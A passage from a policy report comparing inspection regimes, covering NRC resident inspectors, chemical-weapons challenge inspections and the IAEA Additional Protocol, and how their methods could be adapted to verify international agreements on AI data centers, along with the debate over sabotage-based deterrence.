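The access dispute was still unresolved in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). Meanwhile, the department has been loosening its own rules. In August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and weapons plants and canceled four others. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes weaken safety and federal oversight. The department says the changes replace paperwork with accountability for results, but this is harder to believe while the outside Board can't see those results.

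### Inspectors inside civilian reactors

Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses civilian reactors and can fine their owners or order a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

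The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Its rules on inspection are unusually practical:

- The company must provide the inspectors with office space on the site, free of rent.
- Once an inspector has shown identification and met the site's security and radiation-safety requirements, the company must give her the same immediate access as a regular employee.
- Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

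These rules would prevent the kind of delay the county inspector faced at the data center's gate, where a background check would take several weeks. A resident inspector passes her background check before anything goes wrong. The plant can still have fences, armed guards and locked doors, because she can get through them without waiting for the company's permission.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also oversees security at nuclear plants. At least once every three years, a trained team stages a mock attack on each plant, using weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets. NRC inspectors judge whether the attackers could have destroyed enough equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. During the 1990s, an earlier version of these exercises found significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants tested. Guards now have weeks of notice before an exercise, partly because the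 plant needs a second shift to protect it from real attackers. They may therefore perform better than they would without notice.

The mock attackers follow a secret description of the threat that a plant must be able to withstand, including the attackers' numbers and weapons. It doesn't cover attacks by a foreign military, such as the drone strikes on the Gulf data centers. NRC rules treat defense against those attacks as the government's job and don't require a company to design a plant to withstand them.

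### Safeguards Information and the public

A 1980 law lets the NRC restrict unclassified details of plant security, such as alarm layouts, guards' response plans and the number of guards on a shift. These details are called Safeguards Information. Access generally requires a specific reason and a background check that includes fingerprints. Anyone who discloses the information without permission can face civil or criminal penalties.

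The law also requires the NRC to use the minimum restrictions needed. The NRC may restrict information only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage much more likely. This is a useful check on the mosaic argument, because an official would have to explain how releasing a particular fact would help an attacker.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes most safety inspection reports for individual plants, including the inspectors' findings and its rating of each serious problem. For security inspections, it usually publishes only a cover letter that says whether inspectors found a problem, without describing the problem. Its public report to Congress gives overall results of the mock attacks used to test plant security, but doesn't name the plants that did badly.

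People living near a nuclear plant can learn that inspectors visited and whether they found a problem, but not whether it was a broken camera or guards who couldn't reach the reactor in time. Similarly, readers of a redacted AI safety report know that something is missing but not what it is. Describing an unrepaired weakness would help an attacker, but the case for secrecy is much weaker once the company has fixed it. The NRC could publish more about old problems without revealing current defenses.

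### Changes at the NRC in 2025 and 2026

President Trump has reduced the NRC's independence from the White House. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. In June he removed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without accusing him of misconduct. The law gives commissioners fixed terms so that they can make unpopular safety decisions, and Hanson's removal may make the others more reluctant to do so.

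Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, directed the NRC to license reactors faster, rewrite most of its rules, and make inspections and security requirements less burdensome. The rewrite covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The NRC has already revised its reactor inspection and security programs and reorganized its staff. The senators who signed the letter support a more efficient regulator, but they asked whether anyone had studied the combined effect of these changes on safety and independent oversight.

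Some of the changes may be sensible, since enforcing a costly rule that prevents few accidents takes inspectors' time away from greater dangers. But an inspector's right to enter a plant whenever she wants is less useful if her agency cuts her inspection hours there.

Another order from May 2025 created a program under which the Department of Energy can authorize privately built test reactors without an NRC license. The department wants these reactors to succeed and also decides whether they are safe. Congress ended that combination of roles for commercial reactors in 1974.

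### Whether cleared inspectors stay independent

Critics of cleared inspectors worry about capture, meaning that a regulator comes to share the interests of the industry it oversees. An inspector who works beside the same engineers for years may start to see their problems as her own, and may hope to work for the company one day. When no outsider can check her evidence, nobody may notice that she has become too lenient.

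The clearest example of leniency involved NRC managers more than resident inspectors. In 2001 NRC staff feared that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait until its planned spring refueling, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision to delay the shutdown.

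In 2007, twenty years after the shutdown at Peach Bottom, a former security manager told the NRC that guards at the plant were sleeping on duty. The NRC asked the plant's owner to investigate, and the owner reported finding no evidence. Although the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant the whole time, the problem was not proved until a guard filmed his sleeping colleagues and gave the video to a television station.

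The NRC tries to prevent capture by moving resident inspectors after at most seven years at a plant. Its inspector general can also investigate the NRC itself, which is how the public learned why the agency had waited at Davis-Besse. These measures don't always work, but the results were much worse at Rocky Flats, where the inspectors worked for the department that ran the plant. Capture is a better reason to add overseers, such as state inspectors and protected whistleblowers, than to remove on-site inspectors.

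Critics also argue that a cleared inspector may find a danger and be unable to tell anyone, which is partly true. The Board is not allowed to publish the department's internal deliberations, and an NRC inspector who described a gap in a plant's defenses could be committing a crime. If the department can also delay the Board's ordinary safety reports, officials may be the only ones who know about a danger to thousands of nearby residents.

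But an inspector can often warn the public without revealing a secret. The Board could say that glove boxes at Los Alamos lacked fire suppression without explaining how to make a plutonium core. It could also list the meetings and documents that the department had refused it, so Congress and reporters knew where to press for answers without learning what the documents said. Without clearances, the Board's staff would have learned much less about either problem.

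The Board's recent troubles come more from its dependence on the president and the department than from secrecy. Congress could let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors, as they could before the 2019 law. It could also give the department a deadline for reviewing inspectors' reports. After the deadline, the Board would publish them unless the department had identified a specific secret to remove.

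## Inspecting secret sites under arms control treaties

The inspectors at American nuclear plants hold clearances from the government whose secrets they see. A country that admits foreign inspectors can't rely on its own background checks, and some of them might report to a rival's spies. Arms control treaties reduce this risk through managed access, which lets inspectors answer their question without learning unrelated secrets. The two sides agree on limits, such as covering some equipment or opening only a sample of rooms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most detailed rules for managed access. Researchers now want similar inspections for AI data centers, though no country appears to have agreed to any.

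### A challenge inspection step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the convention, mostly by visiting sites that governments have declared to it. The OPCW completed its 1,000th inspection in July 2001. If a country suspects another of cheating, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which may take place at any site, including an undeclared one on a military base. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the accused country has no right to refuse. The procedure, most of which is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, has seven steps:

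1. The accusing country names the site, the rule it thinks the other country has broken, and its evidence. It sends the request to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, on which 41 countries sit.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarters majority of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.
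3. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border or airport. No inspector may be a citizen of either country. The accuser may send an observer, and if the host refuses to admit him, the final report must record the refusal.
4. The two sides settle the boundary of the inspection area. The host may propose a different boundary, but it must contain the whole area that the accuser named. If they still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary applies.
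5. During these talks the inspectors watch the exits. They may film traffic, check most departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples just outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars.
6. The host must let the team into the area within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see in each building.
7. The inspectors have 84 hours on the site unless the host agrees to more. Their report gives the facts they found and assesses how far the host cooperated.

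Managed access applies mainly in step six. The host may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis so that it shows only whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also have the inspectors pick only a certain number of buildings or rooms to inspect.

If the host withholds something from the inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is unrelated to the accusation. For instance, the host could lift one corner of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures needed to protect national security, but the convention forbids using them to hide a violation.

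Random choice protects most of a site's secrets and can still catch a large violation. Suppose that a site has $N$ rooms, that $k$ of them contain something illegal, and that the inspectors pick $n$ at random. Their chance of entering at least one of the illegal rooms is

$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

If a site has 100 rooms and inspectors visit 20, they have a 20% chance of finding a single illegal room and a 68% chance of finding at least one of five. The host may have up to five days between the first notice and entry, which it can use to move everything into one room. This would help someone hide a few flasks of nerve agent, but it would help much less with an AI training run that fills half the building. Inspectors who could recognize the training run would have a 97% chance of finding it after visiting five rooms.

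### Why nobody has used it

No country had used the procedure by February 2026, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. That month, five European governments said that Russia had killed Navalny, the opposition leader, in prison with the toxin epibatidine. In March, Germany told the Executive Council that Russia had a second, undeclared chemical weapons program (Korczynski 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*).

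Even so, the five governments asked Russia for an explanation rather than an inspection. Russia had ten days to reply and took about eight, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). France sent the council another note about the matter in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). No government seems to have requested a challenge inspection by early December.

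An inspection would probably have found little. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and removed the traces before inspectors came. RFE/RL made the same point after Russia's earlier attempt to poison Navalny, in 2020. The convention's drafters were thinking of large factories and stockpiles, which are hard to conceal. If a country demands an inspection of a small laboratory and the inspectors find nothing, the country loses credibility, and perhaps the inspectors do too.

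Governments have avoided challenge inspections in bigger cases too. In Syria, they relied on special fact-finding missions instead, as the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) recounts. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. A law-journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that they should have asked for an inspection and questions their choice of one target.

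It is hard to say whether the procedure has failed, because the threat of inspectors arriving with 12 hours' notice may have discouraged some governments from building nerve-agent factories, and nobody can count those cases. The OPCW has at least practiced the procedure, including in a trial in the United States in 2001. But the record suggests that governments hesitate to request an inspection that begins with a public accusation. An AI treaty would do better to make visits routine, so that requesting one does not imply an accusation.

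### The Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its ordinary inspections cover the material countries declare. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency drew up a stronger, voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that join must describe every building on their nuclear sites and report related activities, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

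Under the protocol, the IAEA normally gives 24 hours' written notice of a visit and states its reasons. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for other work, they can ask to see any building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. This access is much faster than in a challenge inspection. The agency can also ask to take environmental samples at places the country never declared. If the country can't provide access there, it must try to satisfy the agency at a neighboring location or by other means.

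A country may ask for managed access for three purposes: to stop weapons know-how from spreading, to meet safety or physical-protection requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The limits on access must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A country may therefore keep its guards and locked vaults, but it can't use them as a reason to stop inspectors from checking this. It can also tell the agency in advance which rooms are sensitive, so the two sides don't have to argue about them when inspectors arrive.

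The American version of the protocol has a large exception that lets the government exclude activities of direct national security significance. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the agency doesn't need to check whether the country is building them. The same exception would ruin an agreement on advanced AI, because governments already describe the most important data centers as national security assets.

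A dispute with Iran shows that a state can delay inspections even when the rules are good. Iran was applying the protocol provisionally in January 2020, when the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared places where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused, saying the agency was relying on fabricated intelligence from Israel. The agency's board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and Iran agreed to the visits in late August. Inspectors had taken samples at both places by the end of September, eight months after a request that should have needed only a day's notice. Laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples from both places. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

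Iran disputed the agency's grounds for requesting access, so managed access was not the obstacle. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles such disputes better because the accused country has no vote on whether the evidence is good enough. The eight-month delay did limited harm in Iran because uranium particles can last for years. The same delay would be far more damaging in a dispute over AI, because an operator could finish a training run and delete the logs in that time.

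### What inspectors would need to know about a data center

The fullest plan for checking an AI agreement comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They planned for a difficult case, in which the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and each suspects the other of using all the resources of a state to cheat. An inspector would have to establish several facts:

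| Fact | How to check it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are and how many there are | Count them, then watch them with cameras | A complete register of existing chips; chips that can report their own location securely |
| How much power they draw | Read meters inside the site | A way to tell from the power draw what the chips are doing, even if the operator is trying to mislead |
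| Whether they are training a large model | Limit the connections between groups of chips; rerun samples of the logged work | Approved network equipment; a data center that both sides trust |
| Whether the model that outsiders test is the one in use | Run both in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved | Chips that can withstand a state's attempts to tamper with them |

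Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, without using the computers or exposing any model weights. The best precedent is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year. Inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Covered servers would be just as easy to count, though someone would have to confirm that each contained the declared number of chips.

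Large numbers of chips are also hard to move. A server with eight AI chips can weigh about 130 kilograms, so a data center with 100,000 chips would hold some 1,600 metric tons of servers. An operator could delete files during a five-day delay, but inspectors at the exits would notice trucks taking servers away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers normally have security cameras already. The treaty partners would need their own cameras, or proof that nobody had altered the operator's footage.

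### Finding chips that a country has not declared

Counting a country's declared chips is of little use if it has another 100,000 hidden in a mountain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adopting an IAEA practice in which inspectors check for hidden rooms by comparing a building with its plans. They should start during construction, which would be especially useful for underground halls like those the UAE is considering. Records from suppliers of cooling and power equipment could point to secret sites, and infrared satellite images could show their waste heat. These methods would be hard to use on a well-guarded data center under the sea.

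Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. Few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. According to Belfield, each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He proposes letting countries import the best chips only if they accept international checks. This would give a country a reason to admit inspectors, but a weaker one once it can make good chips itself.

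Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send a chip a question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes $t$ seconds and $c$ is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}$$

A chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometers of the server that queried it. This is enough to show that the chip hasn't been moved to another continent, without revealing its exact address to an attacker. But each chip would have to sign its answers with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could sign them from anywhere. Existing chips don't protect their keys well enough to prevent this.

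### Checking the work without reading the code

Power readings would give inspectors a rough upper limit on how many chips are running without showing them any customer's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power alone would reveal what kind of work the chips are doing, because an operator could disguise a training run. At a site with its own power plant, inspectors would also need their own meter.

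A more promising method is to account for the chips' time. Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in California's law, and that each chip does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. A banned run would then need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3{,}600}\approx 69\ \text{million chip-hours}$$

A site with 100,000 such chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the operator can prove what the chips were doing for 147 million of those hours, about 68%, the remaining hours are too few for a banned run, and their use can stay secret. The proof is harder if the country could spread one run over many sites, since every site's unexplained hours then count toward the total. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

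The operator could prove part of its account by letting inspectors rerun a few logged jobs and compare the results. But rerunning a job requires the code and data, which are among the things a company most wants to protect. The rerun would have to happen in a data center that both countries were confident couldn't leak, and no such data center exists. Belfield describes a less revealing check in which an auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. If a chip can't solve its puzzle in time, it may be busy with undeclared work, but the check doesn't reveal what that work is.

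Scher and Thiergart's best idea may be to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to all of its weights, whereas chips answering customers only have to receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore divide a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit a second as an example for the slow connection, compared with 400 gigabits or more on an ordinary fast link.

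Meta's Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion weights. If each correction takes 16 bits, one full exchange takes 16 seconds on the fast link. On the slow one it takes

$$\frac{405\times10^{9}\times16}{10^{6}}\approx 6.5\ \text{million seconds}$$

or 75 days. Even if engineers compressed each correction to a single bit, the exchange would take almost five days, and a training run needs a great many exchanges. The same connection could still carry about 28,000 tokens of text a second.

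Inspectors could check the cables by eye and leave cameras behind, without seeing the code, the weights or customers' questions. They would need to shield each group against hidden radio links. The limit is a rare measure that helps both security and inspection, because it would also slow down a thief copying the weights. The SL5 draft restricts outgoing data for the same reason.

However, Scher and Thiergart's cable limits would be less effective against later stages of training, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts looks much like answering customers. Developers now put much more computing into these stages, and Scher and Thiergart expected that agreements might one day have to cover them.

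Inspectors can also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews held in neutral places, with guarantees of safety, as feasible within a year, along with asylum for whistleblowers. Most of their other methods need years of research. One of the quicker ones is a tamper-proof processor beside each chip that would check what the chip is doing, which they estimate engineers could design and test in under two years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors could check whether a site has the security measures an agreement requires. Such inspections would push careless operators to harden their sites.

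### Keeping AI chips apart from other secrets

Scher and Thiergart recommend that countries use AI data centers only for AI and build them away from sensitive military facilities. If ordinary computers share the building, inspectors can't tell how much of the power goes to AI. Enforcement is also harder, since cutting off the power might shut down a hospital's records system along with a banned training run. If a military facility is nearby, foreign inspectors might see something secret on their way to the servers, so the host would have a legitimate reason to delay or restrict every visit.

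Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could follow this advice within a year or two, and it costs little if they choose the site before construction starts. The United States is doing the opposite by offering companies land on military bases. The advice also has a drawback for defenders, because an enemy can more easily destroy only the AI chips if they are in a building of their own, far from any hospital or barracks.

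### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think that vulnerability is useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage can deter any country from racing to build superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

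Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an owner who controlled such a system could dominate the other powers, and that a system nobody controlled would endanger everyone. A rival therefore can't safely wait until the project succeeds. It could interfere in many ways, from spying and quiet cyberattacks on a training run to attacks on power plants and, as a last resort, missile strikes on the data center. Since every government knows this, none should expect its own bid to succeed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the great powers.

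In securitization theory, this is an unusually open securitizing move. It presents a foreign company's computers as a threat to a state's survival, and therefore treats a peacetime attack on them as something a reasonable government might do. No government appears to have adopted it as declared policy.

The threat of attack works only while the sites remain vulnerable, so hardening them weakens the deterrent. If a country puts its best data center under a mountain, with its own reactor and no outside network, its rival might attack before the site is finished or plan to use heavier weapons.

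One reply is that governments can't see what they are supposed to deter. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival could easily misjudge how close a project is. Satellite images don't show new algorithms, so a government might miss a real attempt to build superintelligence, or bomb a data center that was only running a chatbot.

Sabotage may also achieve too little, because an AI developer with a second copy of its weights could try to restart elsewhere, as most of Amazon's customers did after the strikes in the Gulf. But AI chips are scarce, so destroying a large AI campus would probably delay its owner by many months, which could matter a great deal in a close race.

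The threat is least believable between nuclear powers. Iran struck American-owned buildings in the Emirates and Bahrain, not on American soil, so the Gulf war offers little evidence about whether China would bomb a data center in the United States, or the United States one in China. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but an isolated network resists them better than it resists other kinds of sabotage. Hendrycks has since defended the idea, mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. That may be true of an unrestrained race, but an agreement with inspections is also an alternative.

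### Whether hardening calms rivals or alarms them

Precedents from nuclear strategy suggest that hardening data centers could make conflict either less or more likely. Both superpowers put missiles in hardened silos, which many strategists thought made war less likely because neither side could hope to destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. They worried more about defenses against incoming missiles. A country that could block retaliation might feel free to strike first, so the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defenses by treaty in 1972. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, a bombproof data center is more like a missile defense than a silo, because it protects a project that rivals are counting on being able to stop.

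Most hardening should not alarm anyone. A fence, a vetted staff and a roof that withstands a small drone keep out criminals and terrorists without protecting the site from a major power. Better protection for model weights has mixed effects on rivals. They benefit if terrorists can't steal a dangerous model, but the same measures shut out their own spies, who may be the only people telling them that a project is harmless. Without those sources, a rival government is likely to assume that the project is dangerous.

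Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the clearest example of a hardened site that caused alarm. Iran built it inside a mountain and told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France exposed it. Iran said the plant needed protection from military attack, which was a real danger. Western governments took the secrecy and the location as signs that Iran wanted a bomb.

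IAEA inspectors then visited Fordow for more than 15 years, but the United States bombed it in June 2025. Shortly before, the agency had reported that Iran held over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. Inspections can calm a rival only if the findings are reassuring. The visits to Fordow still gave governments years of reliable information while they had time to negotiate, and governments lost much of that information when Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attack.

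Inspections of AI data centers could do the job that spies do now, with less guesswork. A country could secure its networks against theft and still let foreign inspectors confirm that its chips are in small groups with slow cables between them. It would have reason to worry about who the inspectors were, since American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, as newspapers reported in 1999. Inspectors would also learn where the cooling pumps are, which could help a saboteur. The host could cover the pumps and choose the inspectors' route, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because inspectors don't need to see the pumps to count chips.

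Before rivals are ready to allow visits, they could agree not to hide AI data centers from each other's satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in their 1972 arms treaties, agreeing not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. An AI version would rule out undeclared underground halls and covers meant to hide a site's cooling equipment, but operators could keep their guards, encryption and blast walls.
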